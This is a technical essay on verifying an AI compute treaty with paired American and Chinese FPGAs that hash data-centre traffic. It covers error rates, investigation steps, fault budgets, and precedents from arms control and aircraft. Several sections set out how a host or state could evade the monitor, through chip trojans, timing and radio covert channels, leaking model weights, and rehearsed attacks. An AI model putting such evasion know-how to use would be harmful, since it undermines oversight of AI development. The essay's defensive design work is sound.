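Test data that both parties choose jointly would be better evidence, because anyone can compute the correct hash in advance. A chip that returns the wrong hash is faulty or has been tampered with, but a correct hash does not rule out a trojan that responds only to one rare pattern. The investigators therefore have to weigh probabilities, which requires knowing how often untampered chips produce different outputs.

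### How often honest chips would disagree

Most FPGAs keep their configuration in ordinary memory cells, and a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower can flip a bit there. Engineers measure the rate of these upsets in FIT (failures in time), the number of events in a billion hours of operation. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* gives New York City rates of 5 FIT per megabit of configuration memory for the company's 16-nanometre chips, 40 to 74 for its 28-nanometre chips, and 0.7 for its newer 7-nanometre chips. Most flipped bits do no harm because the circuit does not use them. AMD estimates that about 5% of upsets affect a typical design and that the share never exceeds 10%.

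I found no comparable table for a Chinese vendor's FPGAs, so the estimate below uses AMD's highest 28-nanometre figure for the Chinese chip. The memory sizes are also assumptions, within the range of tens of millions to billions of bits that *The Impact of Terrestrial Radiation on FPGAs in Data Centers* (Keller and Wirthlin, 2021) gives for modern chips.

| | American chip | Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
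| Assumed generation | 16 nm | 28 nm |
| Assumed configuration memory | 200 Mb | 100 Mb |
| Upset rate per megabit | 5 FIT | 74 FIT |
| Upset rate per chip | 1,000 FIT | 7,400 FIT |
| Share that affects the circuit (worst case) | 10% | 10% |
| Rate of mismatches | 100 FIT | 740 FIT |

One module would therefore have 840 such mismatches in a billion hours, or one every 136 years. A fleet of 1,000 modules would have about seven a year. These estimates assume that all the modules are near sea level at New York's latitude, that every harmful upset changes a hash, and that error-correcting codes protect the memories that hold packets.

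At Denver's altitude, the fleet would get 3.76 times as many neutrons as in New York, according to Keller and Wirthlin, which would raise its total to about 28 a year. They also bombarded FPGAs with neutrons and deliberately corrupted their configurations, and they estimate from the results that 100,000 FPGAs in Denver would produce wrong data without warning once every 0.5 to 11 days. For this fleet's 2,000 chips, that is one error every 25 to 550 days, or about one to 15 a year. A total below 28 is plausible because their chips repaired flipped bits as they ran.

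*A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* (Caulfield, Chung and colleagues, 2016) reports that Microsoft monitored FPGAs in 5,760 servers for a month and recorded one flipped configuration bit per 1,025 machine-days. The published rate for the chip implies one per 8,333 machine-days. Keller and Wirthlin suggest the gap arose because the data centre received about eight times as many neutrons as New York. The parties should therefore measure the rate at each site before relying on a calculation.

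Hardware and design faults can also cause failures, and a treaty inspector could mistake them for sabotage. Two of Microsoft's 5,760 chips failed outright during the month, one with an unstable network link and the other with a persistently high rate of upsets. That rate would be about 24 failures a year for this fleet, though two is a very small sample. A third suspected failure turned out to be a bad network cable. Engineers cleared eight memory faults by reconfiguring the FPGAs and later traced them to a mistake in the circuit's logic.

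The estimate for Chinese chips is the weakest part. *Characteristics and Mechanisms of Single Event Effects Caused by Atmospheric Neutrons* describes neutron tests on a package that combines an FPGA with other chips. The tests gave 767 FIT per megabit in the FPGA's block memory, more than ten times AMD's highest figure for its own 28-nanometre chips, but found no upsets in the FPGA's logic blocks.

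A flipped configuration bit also stays flipped, so the chip can keep producing wrong hashes until something rewrites the memory. Many FPGAs can do this themselves by scrubbing, which means reading the configuration in the background and correcting any changed bits. Microsoft's scrubber took about 30 seconds per pass, during which one bad bit could spoil 5.7 million hashes, so the parties should count incidents rather than wrong hashes.

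The less often honest errors cause mismatches, the harder it is for a cheater to pass one off as an accident. Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding how terrestrial radiation impacts FPGAs at scale* reports that scrubbing reduces silent errors by a factor of three to 22, though Wirthlin thinks most products with FPGAs do not use it. Engineers can also harden the circuit. *Soft Error Mitigation and Validation of AES Encryption System Based on FPGA* describes neutron-beam tests in China of encryption circuits on a 28-nanometre American chip. Error-correcting codes alone cut errors by about a third, tripling the logic by 77%, and a mixture of methods by 92%, though the mixture needed about 130% more lookup tables. The choice of chip matters too, since Microchip's *Reliability* advertises a rate of zero FIT for the configuration cells in one of its product lines.

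Packet errors from noise on the fibre could far exceed all these figures, so the module should count groups that fail their checksum separately from unexplained mismatches.

### From a rerun to an investigation

The parties would have to agree in advance how to handle a mismatch. The easiest checks should come first, and each one rules out some innocent causes.

| Step | What happens | Likely cause if the mismatch disappears |
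|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Both chips hash the same packets again | Noise in the light, or a passing fault |
| Reload | Engineers copy out each chip's configuration, then load the agreed bitstream again | A flipped configuration bit |
| Swap | A sealed spare module hashes the same packets | A defect or trojan in one particular chip |
| Laboratory | Both parties examine the removed module | |
| Escalation | The governments take over | |

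The module needs a stored copy of the packets for the rerun. The device that retransmits the traffic already holds about 10 milliseconds of it, or 125 MB on a full link. If the module delays sending its hashes for longer than a rerun takes, it can resolve most transient faults before the hashes are due.

Engineers should copy out the configuration before they reload it, because reloading destroys the evidence. If the copy differs from the agreed bitstream by one bit, a neutron probably flipped that bit. However, a compromised chip could fake the copy, and an attacker could design a trojan that acts once and then behaves normally, so the rerun would look the same as it would after a cosmic ray strike.

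AMD's *Reliability Estimation* (2023) explains that the chance of a second upset in a particular unit depends on that unit's own error rate, not on the size of the fleet. At the New York rate, the chance that at least one module in the fleet would have two mismatches in a given year is only about 3%. A second mismatch in the same module would therefore justify swapping it out, even if both cleared on a rerun.

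Both parties should guard the stock of spares and pick one at random, so that neither can tamper with it beforehand. If the spare gives the same mismatch on the same packets, the cause is probably in the bitstream or in every chip of that model, rather than in the original chip alone. It could be a toolchain bug or a trojan in the whole product line, so the parties should run the packets through an independent implementation before accusing anyone.

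The removed module has handled the host's traffic, so a jointly staffed laboratory on the host's territory would have to cut it open and then destroy it. The laboratory could compare the suspect chip with others from the same batch, though those might also be compromised.

If the laboratory finds nothing, the question becomes political, and Cankaya leaves it out of the technical design. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms treaties, and an AI agreement could have a similar body. Its rules should treat a mismatch between the chips differently from a failure to produce data. In Cankaya's scheme, a host that cannot supply the data behind a hash fails the check outright, whereas disagreement between processors only starts an investigation.

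### Adding a third chip

A third chip from a neutral supplier would help show which of the other two is wrong. If the American and neutral chips produce the same hash and the Chinese chip produces a different one, engineers would look at the Chinese chip first. Cankaya recommends at least three separate computing systems for the guarded facility where computers later check the data behind the hashes. The host would trust one, the monitor another and a third party the last, and each would have its own supply chain, hardware and software. All three get the same input, and their outputs must match before anything leaves the facility.

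Cankaya asks for agreement among all the systems. Two-out-of-three voting, which safety engineers often use so that a machine can keep working after one part fails, would weaken a treaty module. Suppose the host controls the American chip, has a 2% chance of having corrupted the Chinese chip, and has an independent 10% chance of having corrupted a neutral third chip. A false hash would pass a comparison of the American and Chinese chips 2% of the time. It would pass a two-out-of-three vote about 12% of the time, because the host would need to have corrupted only one of the other two chips. If all three had to agree, it would pass 0.2% of the time.

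The module should therefore release a hash only when the American and Chinese chips produce the same one, and use the neutral chip to find the cause of a mismatch. If one of the national chips breaks, the parties could accept matching hashes from the other two chips for a few hours while engineers swap the module. The module would mark those hashes, and the monitor could pick them more often for later checks.

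A third chip would leave each of the other two with a third less of the diverted light. A slower, simpler processor that only rechecked disputed packets would cost less. But fast electronics belonging to one of the parties would have to store those packets and pass them on, which the splitter is meant to avoid.

### Limiting deliberate faults

Even when the gate works perfectly, a corrupted chip can send a little information by producing a wrong hash on purpose. The gate blocks the hash, but the monitor notices the gap. The presence or absence of a gap can stand for a one or a zero, so Cankaya counts one bit of leakage per deliberate fault. The timing of a gap could reveal more. The delay that allows a rerun would reduce this leakage, because the monitor would see no gap after a temporary fault and would learn only the total number of faults at the end of a reporting period.

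Cankaya's remedy is a fault budget, a rate of faults that the host and the monitor agree to tolerate. A higher rate raises suspicion. Engineers already set fault budgets outside treaty verification, and AMD's *Understanding the Soft Error Mitigation Requirement* (2025) says that each component of a system usually needs its own failures-in-time (FIT) budget.

For the fleet of 1,000 modules, with seven honest mismatches expected a year, the parties might allow 14. Chance alone would exceed that in fewer than one year in a hundred. At one bit per fault, a chip that used up the allowance would need about 18 years to send a 256-bit encryption key. The allowance should rise with altitude and with the size of the fleet. Otherwise, a high-altitude data centre would trigger investigations every year, and one at sea level would have room to cheat. Mismatches caused by broken parts that a laboratory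 has identified should not count towards the allowance.

The host can do the same with the data centre's own equipment by pretending that a computer has crashed partway through an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 real hardware failures a day. If the host chose where each answer of up to 8,000 tokens broke off, each failure could carry about 13 bits, or roughly one kilobit a day in total. They suggest screening the hashed traffic for suspicious failure rates and, if that is not enough, having the gateway device add fake failures that outsiders cannot tell from real ones.

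A fault budget for the two-chip module has to cover both chips together, because a mismatch does not show which one failed. Either party could therefore use up the budget and blame the other. If a neutral third chip identified which one had probably failed, the American and Chinese chips could each have their own budget.

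## Which kinds of cheating the pair catches

The argument for the pair is that a cheater needs a trojan in both chips. Four attacks on the module in the American data centre show that this is true for making false reports, but not for causing leaks or breakdowns. In all four attacks, the host is American, the monitor is Chinese, and the comparator works as a gate.

### Four attacks on the module

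In the first attack, a trojan in the American chip hides a forbidden workload by hashing a recording of harmless traffic instead of the real traffic. The Chinese chip's hash won't match, which reveals the cheating, but the real traffic may already have left the building. A one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds to cross a 100 Gb/s link, so the link has to close soon after matching hashes stop arriving.

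In the second, a trojan in the Chinese chip fakes a violation by emitting a hash that matches no data the host has held. The host would fail the check when the monitor later demands the data. The American chip's correct hash prevents this, but the Chinese chip can still cast suspicion on the host by causing occasional mismatches.

The third attack is theft. If the Chinese chip sends pieces of the host's AI model in place of hashes, the gate blocks them. But the chip still has the readable traffic inside it, so a trojan can send that data out some other way while the chip keeps producing correct hashes. This attack needs only one trojan, and comparing the outputs will never reveal it.

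Finally, either chip can stop. Everyone notices at once, but the stoppage itself is the harm, which is why the same link has a second module.

In a Chinese data centre, a trojan in the Chinese chip would hide violations, and one in the American chip would report false ones or steal Chinese companies' models. Cheating may not be equally difficult for the two hosts, because outsiders have studied American FPGAs far more than Chinese ones. That research helps inspectors find tampering, but it could also help a Chinese host corrupt the American chip, so it is unclear which host could cheat more easily.

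### One chip, two chips and three

The table compares the pair with a single chip and with a two-out-of-three vote.

| | One chip | Two that must agree | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | Fail if the chip is corrupt | Fail only if both chips are corrupt and produce the same false hash | Fail if any two chips are corrupt and produce the same false hash |
| Secrecy | Fails if the chip is corrupt, since stolen data can leave disguised as hashes | One corrupt chip cannot disguise data as hashes but may leak it another way | Any of three chips may leak, and two corrupt ones together can disguise data as hashes |
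| Continued operation | Ends when the chip fails | Ends when either chip fails | Survives the failure of any one chip |

The module needs both chips to satisfy both the monitor and the host, because each chip protects only one of them. Suppose the monitor assumes that the host controls the American chip and puts the chance that the host has also corrupted the Chinese chip at 2%. An American chip alone would then give the monitor no assurance. A Chinese chip alone would leave a 2% risk of false reports, and adding the American chip would not lower it. The American chip helps protect the host against stolen data disguised as hashes. If the host assumes that China controls the Chinese chip, that chip alone gives the host no protection, and adding the American chip reduces the risk to the chance that China has corrupted the American chip as well.

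### Why agreement does not keep secrets

Both chips must receive the full traffic to compute the hashes, so a second chip adds a second place where the traffic could leak. Suppose each chip has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. A false report requires both to be corrupt, which has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one is corrupt, and so able to leak, is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With three chips that must all agree, the figures are 0.1% and 27%. A cautious host would consider even 19% too low, since it assumes from the start that the Chinese chip is corrupt.

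The host therefore has to control the paths by which data can leave the module. The most obvious is the fibre that carries the hashes, which the host can watch through a splitter, as in the Secure Gateway Device. With the gate in place, watching the fibre mainly guards against both chips leaking data together.

A corrupt chip could also leak data through timing, conveying one bit per hash by sending it slightly early or late. At 191,000 hashes a second, that is 191 kb/s, enough to leak an encryption key in under two milliseconds or a one-terabyte model in about 16 months. The host's re-timing device, taken from the same design, closes this channel and removes any signal hidden in the colour or brightness of the light.

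The chip can also give off radio waves or vary the current it draws from the power line. Cankaya considers these the fastest such channels to worry about in a data centre and recommends jammers and power-line filters. Cankaya thinks the realistic aim is to keep hidden communication below a few kilobits per second, since reducing it to zero is much harder. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Shielding can therefore protect the model far better than it protects short secrets. The host can enclose a module in metal much more easily than a hall of servers. A spy chip also needs a receiver nearby, and the host controls who enters the building.

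A more thorough defence is to ensure that no chip ever holds a complete secret. To split a message *m* between two chips, a device picks a random string *r* of the same length, gives *r* to one chip, and gives the other the bitwise combination *m* XOR *r*. Each half alone is random noise. This works well for keys, as in the 120-chip device of Mavroudis and colleagues, and the module's random numbers already come from two parties. It works badly for the traffic, because a chip with half a message cannot hash the whole message alone. The two chips would have to compute one hash jointly, so neither could check the other. Splitting the data while also duplicating the calculation would take more chips and a trusted device to do the splitting.

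The host can avoid the problem by encrypting traffic before the module hashes it. Neither chip then learns much more than an eavesdropper on the internet cable outside. A recent proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, places a device controlled by the monitor on all the traffic and has it record only commitments to encrypted data.

A host that chose the keys freely could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys by the same coin flip that supplies the warden's random numbers. But in that protocol both sides' devices learn the result, so a corrupt monitor's device would hold the keys to the host's traffic. The host could instead publish only a hash of its half of the coin flip, receive the monitor's half, and reveal its own half only inside the guarded facility where the later checks take place. The host would then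 be unable to control the key, and the monitor would never learn it.

### When both chips are corrupt

The two trojans can differ, as long as both produce the same false hash for the same packets. For example, one could sit in the silicon of the American chip and the other in the bitstream of the Chinese one. Rivals are very unlikely to plant such a matching pair, but a single attacker could do so much more easily. The splitter sends identical light to both chips, which lets honest chips agree but also lets a host send both trojans the same signal at the same moment.

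A host could get into this position by penetrating the rival's vendor. Because a reciprocal treaty puts identical modules in both countries, one successful penetration would help the host in both. If American intelligence had corrupted both the American and Chinese product lines, the module in America would certify false hashes. In the module in China, both chips would present the same stolen Chinese data as a hash, and the gate would let it through.

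The two failures differ in how long they would last. In China, the host would see that its copy of the outgoing hashes did not match its own records, and it could cut the fibre. In America, the monitor has no traffic to compare with the hashes, so it would notice nothing and would have to rely on evidence from outside the module. When it demanded the data behind a false hash, the host would hand over the harmless recording, and the hash would match. But the computers in the guarded facility also repeat the claimed work, and Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough of these checks would leave a cluster without the time or spare computing power for hidden work. To conceal a large training run, a host would have to produce a convincing volume of innocent work on the same machines, or bring in results from machines that the monitor does not know about.

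A third state could also compromise both vendors. It might want to steal data, or to wreck the agreement by making both chips emit the same false hash, so that an innocent host could not produce the matching data. The host would see the error immediately from its own copy. It would do best to report the error before the monitor picked that hash for checking, but it would still have to persuade the monitor that its records were genuine.

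The host can also cheat without corrupting a vendor, because it keeps the module in its own building. In an hour alone with the module, it could replace the Chinese chip with a lookalike. Guidance from the American defence department, the DoD (2024), lists nine threats to FPGA systems, including a counterfeit part, a configuration file swapped on the finished device, and a doctored version of the vendor's design software. The pair catches each of these if it affects only one chip. The list also includes tampering with the design of a whole chip family, but the department does not count this as a threat at its first level of assurance. A treaty would have to count it, because a rival state could do it. Two other listed threats, tampering with the circuit's own design and with bought-in circuit blocks, could affect both chips through their shared hardware description.

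### When cheating stops paying

A safeguard that an attacker can sometimes defeat may still be good enough if the attacker fears exposure. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) builds a cryptographic theory around this idea. Cryptographers had usually assumed either a "semi-honest" opponent, which follows the rules but studies everything it receives, or a "malicious" one, which does anything it likes. Protocols that protect only against semi-honest opponents are too weak for rivals, while those that withstand malicious ones are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell describe a "covert" adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, and they expect many political and diplomatic opponents to behave this way. Their protocols expose any attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor ε.

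Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties with the rule that cheating is not worthwhile when *q* × *C* > *G*, where *q* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from exposure and *G* the gain from cheating. An attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try again after each failure, but a covert one can't, because its first failure exposes it.

Suppose a host values a secret training run at 10 units and expects to lose 40 if exposed, because the treaty would collapse and its rival would race ahead. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, *q*, exceeds 25%. If the host has corrupted only the American chip, the first false hash causes a mismatch, so *q* is close to 1 and the host should not cheat.

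If the host has also replaced the Chinese chip with a doctored one, and the two trojans disagree in one hidden session out of a hundred, the chance of at least one mismatch over *n* sessions is 1 − 0.99^*n*. A project that needs ten sessions is worth the risk, because it faces a 10% chance of detection and an expected loss of about 4. With fifty sessions, the chance of detection rises to 39% and the expected loss to about 16, which is too high to justify cheating. The break-even point is the 29th session.

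This calculation treats every mismatch as proof of guilt, which overstates the host's risk. If investigators traced only one mismatch in five to deliberate cheating, the host could run 143 sessions before reaching the same risk. The host could also improve its trojans. Cankaya notes that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. Cutting the trojans' failure rate to one in a thousand would move the break-even point to the 288th session, even if investigators traced every mismatch correctly.

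The rule also depends on whether the cheater keeps its gains after exposure. Aumann and Lindell give several definitions of security, which differ partly on this point. Under one, a cheater may learn the other party's secrets even if it is exposed, while under the strictest, an exposed cheater learns nothing. If the cheater keeps the gain, deterrence requires *C* > *G*/*q*. If exposure wipes out the gain, it requires only *C* > *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With a 90% chance of detection, the cost of exposure would have to exceed 1.11 times the gain in the first case and only 0.11 times in the second.

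This is another reason to prefer the gate, which stops data disguised as hashes before it reaches the monitor. It is also a reason to close the link after a mismatch, because a host keeps whatever it gained from forbidden traffic that has already left.

Exposure deters more if the evidence convinces outsiders. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the theory with a certificate that an honest party can publish after detecting cheating. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party, and the paper argues that the fear of public humiliation makes even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. The module cannot produce evidence this conclusive, because a mismatch does not show whose chip is at fault.

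The theory applies less well to a state that no longer cares about exposure. A government that has decided to abandon the treaty can cut the fibre, and the module can then at best warn the other side promptly. A third state that has signed nothing may also have little to lose from exposure.

### Choosing chips by lottery

Arms-control researchers have worked out procedures that make tampering harder when neither side will let the other be the last to examine a device in private. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes one for warhead inspections. The two parties design the device together, so that neither faces a component it does not understand. The host then examines several identical copies until it is satisfied that they will leak nothing. The monitor picks one of them at random for the inspection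 and takes one or more others home to take apart. The parties store the remaining copies under joint seal as spares. They test the chosen copy together and then use it.

The host is the last to examine the copies in private, but it does not know which one the monitor will use and which ones the monitor will dismantle. Suppose the host prepares ten copies and the monitor dismantles three. If the host has doctored two, the chance that the monitor uses a doctored copy and dismantles only clean ones is 13%. No other number of doctored copies gives the host better odds. The chance that at least one doctored copy reaches the monitor's laboratory is 53%, but if the laboratory recognises a trojan only half the time, the chance of exposure drops to 28%. Even half may be optimistic, given how hard dopant trojans are to detect.

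Aumann and Lindell use the same method in software. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens and checks all but one, then uses the last. With ten copies, a single bad one escapes the check one time in ten. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, describe a version with radiographs. To show that 25 warheads are identical to a reference item, the host prepares 26 negative images, and the inspector decides at random which negative goes with which item. If one warhead is a fake, it passes only if the inspector happens to assign it the one negative made for it, so the host is caught 96% of the time.

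The two-chip module would need two lotteries. In America, the Chinese government would deliver a batch of Chinese FPGAs, and the American host would choose one for the module and others for its laboratory to dismantle in search of leaks. The monitor would do the same with a batch of American FPGAs. Neither party could then prepare a particular chip for a particular site. The monitor could also take home some unused Chinese chips from the same sealed store to check that nobody had swapped them.

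A lottery catches tampering with individual chips but does little against a trojan in a whole product line, because every chip in the batch would contain it and the laboratory would have no clean one for comparison. The pair fails if someone replaces both chips in a single module, but it exposes a false hash from one vendor's entire product line, so the two methods work well together.

Detection is less likely across a large fleet. If the parties made 1,050 modules, installed 1,000 and dismantled 50 at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 20 doctored modules, assuming the laboratory never missed a trojan. If only one module were doctored, the chance of finding it would be less than 5%. A host that can route its hidden traffic through one link needs only one doctored module, so the busiest links should get a larger share of the tests.

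MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and say that people often invoke it without understanding how it would work in the field. Their paper leaves out the case in which one party is not committed to the agreement, which an AI treaty between rivals has to plan for. They do note that a dishonest host has some reason for restraint because it will soon be the monitor on a visit to the other side, as it would be under a reciprocal AI treaty.

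### Hardware from one side, firmware from the other

Another approach divides a single device between the two parties. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes identifying the modules that matter most to each party and letting one party supply a module in a way that the other can still trust. Sandia has since developed a concrete version, a warhead-inspection device built around an FPGA, which Brotz, Polack and colleagues describe in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (2023). They chose an FPGA because it is flexible enough for many kinds of measurement and lacks a microprocessor's surplus functions, which an attacker might exploit.

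Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divide the supply of the device between the host and the inspector. The device has a "red" side, which processes the sensitive measurements, and a "black" side, which receives only the harmless result and communicates with the user. The host supplies the red hardware, the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it, and each party brings its own black side. The host can be confident that its hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector can be confident that its firmware does the agreed calculation.

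The host could still build a trojan into the hardware to falsify the result, but it would have to design the trojan without knowing exactly what circuit the inspector will load. Cankaya and colleagues likewise argue that, for FPGAs in general, an attacker in the supply chain cannot anticipate the circuit. The argument is weaker for a treaty module, because both governments would know the hashing circuit for years and SHA-3 is a public standard. It would be stronger if the parties bought chips that had left the factory before the negotiations began, much as Kütt and Glaser relied on the age of their processor.

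Applying Sandia's split to the pair would undo the pair's main benefit. If Chinese engineers wrote the American chip's bitstream as well as their own, both chips could present the same stolen data as a hash. If American engineers wrote both, the host could make the chips agree on a false report. The other party would then have to rely on checking bitstreams against their source, which is difficult. The split also suits a warhead check better because that check produces a short result, whereas a stream of 191,000 hashes a second gives malicious firmware far more room to hide data.

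Each chip in the pair should come from the same party as its bitstream, and the other party should check both as well as it can. Sandia's second idea is easier to apply here, because a black side from each party corresponds to a comparator from each party.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar division of roles for the later stage, when someone has to repeat a calculation to check it. The host can repeat it inside an enclosure that the monitor controls, or the monitor can repeat it inside an enclosure that the host controls. The paper's third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data.

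### Who holds the module

These procedures all fail if one party can spend time alone with the finished module. Philippe and colleagues say that the viability of trusted inspection equipment depends on who supplies it and who has custody of it last. They report that most projects end up assuming the host supplies the equipment, which makes it easy for the host to trust and very hard for the inspector to trust. They think inspector-supplied equipment has more potential than people assume, and they describe a protocol for it. The inspector brings a device that gives a one-bit answer. The host runs the inspection with the inspector present and commits to the result without revealing it. The host then owns the device and can test it, even to destruction, before releasing the answer.

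A network monitor can't wait that long, because it has to report continuously. The parties could still borrow the rule that equipment which has handled the host's secrets never goes home with the inspector. Modules would stay in the host's country, and the host could dismantle retired ones while the monitor's staff watched. Only unused copies from the lottery would leave. Nobody could then collect secrets that a chip had covertly stored. MacArthur and colleagues add that no component should retain sensitive data after it loses power. For the module, this favours FPGAs without built-in flash memory, because flash keeps its contents when the power is off.

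Neither side should have sole control of the module while it is running, since Brotz treats whoever last had sole control as the supplier. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters and the devices they touch. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts, replacing them and sending them to a laboratory if necessary. Seals would add protection, but Cankaya doubts that they could stop a highly capable state on their own. A monitor could also try to get data out by recruiting an inspector or guard, so Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another.

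In December 2015, Marleau (2015), a Sandia researcher, stressed to a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms-control scientists in Beijing that certification and authentication apply to the whole system as well as to the hardware. Here, that system includes the power supply, the fibres and the technicians who install the module. Cankaya lists how to install and power network taps securely among the open research questions.

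## Earlier systems that cross-check dissimilar hardware

A spare computer protects against a broken part, but not against a mistake that every copy contains. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's position and orientation, with identical hardware and software. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, recount how a numeric overflow made the backup unit shut itself down and, moments later, did the same to the active one, and the rocket was lost. Safety engineers try to prevent such failures through design diversity, building redundant copies differently so that one flaw does not disable all of them. They have used it in airliners and nuclear reactors for decades, and a few researchers have tried similar ideas against tampered chips.

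### The Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 airliner, in service since June 1995, is the closest match to the treaty module. The pilot's controls send electrical signals to three primary flight computers, which calculate how far each control surface on the wings and tail should move. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy throughout the system, including the computers, electrical and hydraulic power, and communication paths.

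Each of the three computers contains three processors, called lanes. Yeh (2005) explains in the patent application *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* that the lanes use dissimilar processors and compilers. A compiler translates a program into a particular processor's instructions, much as an FPGA toolchain turns a hardware description into a bitstream. If a design error disables one type of processor, the other two lanes in each computer keep working. The processors came from Intel, Motorola and AMD, all American companies, so Boeing was guarding against design mistakes, not a hostile government.

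According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), all nine lanes calculate the same commands at the same time. In each computer, one lane transmits the result, and any two lanes can shut out a third whose output is wrong. The three computers then exchange their commands, and each picks the middle value. If they calculate 4.9, 5.0 and 12.0 degrees for the same surface, all three send 5.0. With averaging, the faulty computer's value would have raised the command to 7.3. The aircraft may carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer out of action.

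The lanes, which Bartley calls "identical", do the same job on different hardware. Palin (2000), an engineer at the supplier, GEC-Marconi, wrote in a programmers' newsgroup that the flight control software is an Ada program compiled for three different processors with three different compilers.

Boeing had planned more diversity than this. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), it initially had three teams at the supplier write separate programs, which was standard practice. The teams' repeated requests for Boeing to clarify its specification slowed the work, so Boeing chose to have one team write a single program. The newspaper relied on an anonymous source, but two of the supplier's engineers later confirmed the change. Pilgrim (2002) wrote that the three original languages were C, Ada and PL/M, and that all three processors ran a subset of Ada after the change. Gillon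 (2002), who worked on the project from before its launch until the aircraft entered service, instead attributed the switch to decisions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and wrote that the switch "came very late in the day".

Both reasons may be right. The teams' questions also suggest a limit to separate programming. If Boeing's engineers explained the specification to all three teams, any of the engineers' misunderstandings could have ended up in all three programs.

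The finished 777 therefore does roughly what the treaty module would do. Engineers write one source, separate tools translate it, and different chips run the result and check each other. This can expose an error in one processor or compiler, but not in the common source. On several early test flights, the computers shut down all rudder control because the rudder's reported position differed from the commanded one by about two degrees. The Seattle Times traced this to programmers who had not anticipated how much the tail would flex. Using different processors did not prevent the shutdowns, because they all ran the same program with the same limit. The engineers fixed the problem by widening the limit.

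The treaty module's hash circuit is much simpler than a flight control program, and anyone can test it against published examples. The circuit that decides which bytes to hash is more vulnerable to a mistake shared by both chips. If the common hardware description made both chips skip packets of some unusual length, neither chip would record those packets and the hashes would still match.

The 777's computers were also hard to integrate, even though they used common source code. At first the supplier could not run all three at once without crashing the data bus connecting them. In the spring of 1994, weeks before the first flight, it still could not keep all three running for long. One supplier complained that an Ada statement expected to become about three machine steps turned into 20. The final software arrived in April 1995, 11 months late. A treaty module is far smaller, but its two toolchains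 come from companies that have never worked together, so the parties should allow time for similar problems.

After the FAA approved the aircraft, the agency's national software expert told the newspaper that he could not say the software was safe, only that its developers had followed FAA procedures. A treaty partner would have even less reason to accept a record of good procedure as proof, since the other side's engineers would have written it.

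### Two lanes instead of three

In a patent application, Yeh calls the 777's arrangement expensive because it uses so much hardware, and proposes three computers with two dissimilar lanes each. When a computer's two lanes disagree, that computer withdraws and another takes over, which engineers call fail-passive behaviour. A three-lane computer is fail-operational because it can identify the faulty lane and keep working.

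The pair of FPGAs is also fail-passive, and placing two modules on each link gives it something like Yeh's spare computers. But a design error in one type of processor would affect that lane in all of Yeh's computers at once, so they might all withdraw together. Similarly, a trojan in an entire Chinese or American product line could make both modules on a link fail on the same packet. The second module therefore mainly protects against broken parts. Building it with chips from a different American vendor and a different Chinese vendor would make a simultaneous stoppage harder to arrange, although a government might be able to corrupt two of its own companies.

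Yeh's application also specifies how to react when two lanes disagree. The electronics that drive the control surfaces keep an error score for each computer. They add a fixed amount when the lanes differ by more than a threshold, subtract another amount when the lanes agree, and disable the computer when its score passes a limit. For example, if they add 3, subtract 1 and have a limit of 10, a persistent fault disables the computer at the fourth comparison, while the score from a single glitch returns to zero after three comparisons in which the lanes agree.

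A treaty module could use such a score to decide when to lock itself, while its comparator still blocked every mismatched hash. But with these settings, a chip that got every fifth hash wrong would never reach the limit, because four correct hashes would more than cancel each error. At 191,000 hashes a second, it could spoil 38,200 every second without locking the module. The module should therefore also count its total errors against a fault budget. The score suits aircraft because accidental faults either persist or go away, and are not timed to avoid an alarm.

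### Airbus's two types of computer

Airbus diversified its software as well. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes flight computers with two channels, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel moves the control surface, and the monitoring channel checks that it does so correctly. If their results differ significantly, relays disconnect the computer's outputs and a standby computer takes over.

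The two channels in each Airbus flight control computer have basically the same hardware design but different software. Airbus uses different processors in its primary and secondary computers. On the A380, the primary computers use PowerPC processors and the secondary computers use SHARC. The two types also have different functional specifications, software and software-generation tools. According to Sommerville's lecture slides *Airbus fcs* (2004), the two types of computer come from different suppliers.

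Airbus can compare the outputs of separately written programs because its monitoring tolerates small differences between flight commands. Hashes must match exactly, but separately written programs also suit hashing because the SHA-3 standard fixes every bit of the output, so two teams that follow it correctly will produce the same hash for the same input. The two governments could each write their own hardware description, provided they first agreed on which bytes go into each hash and in what order.

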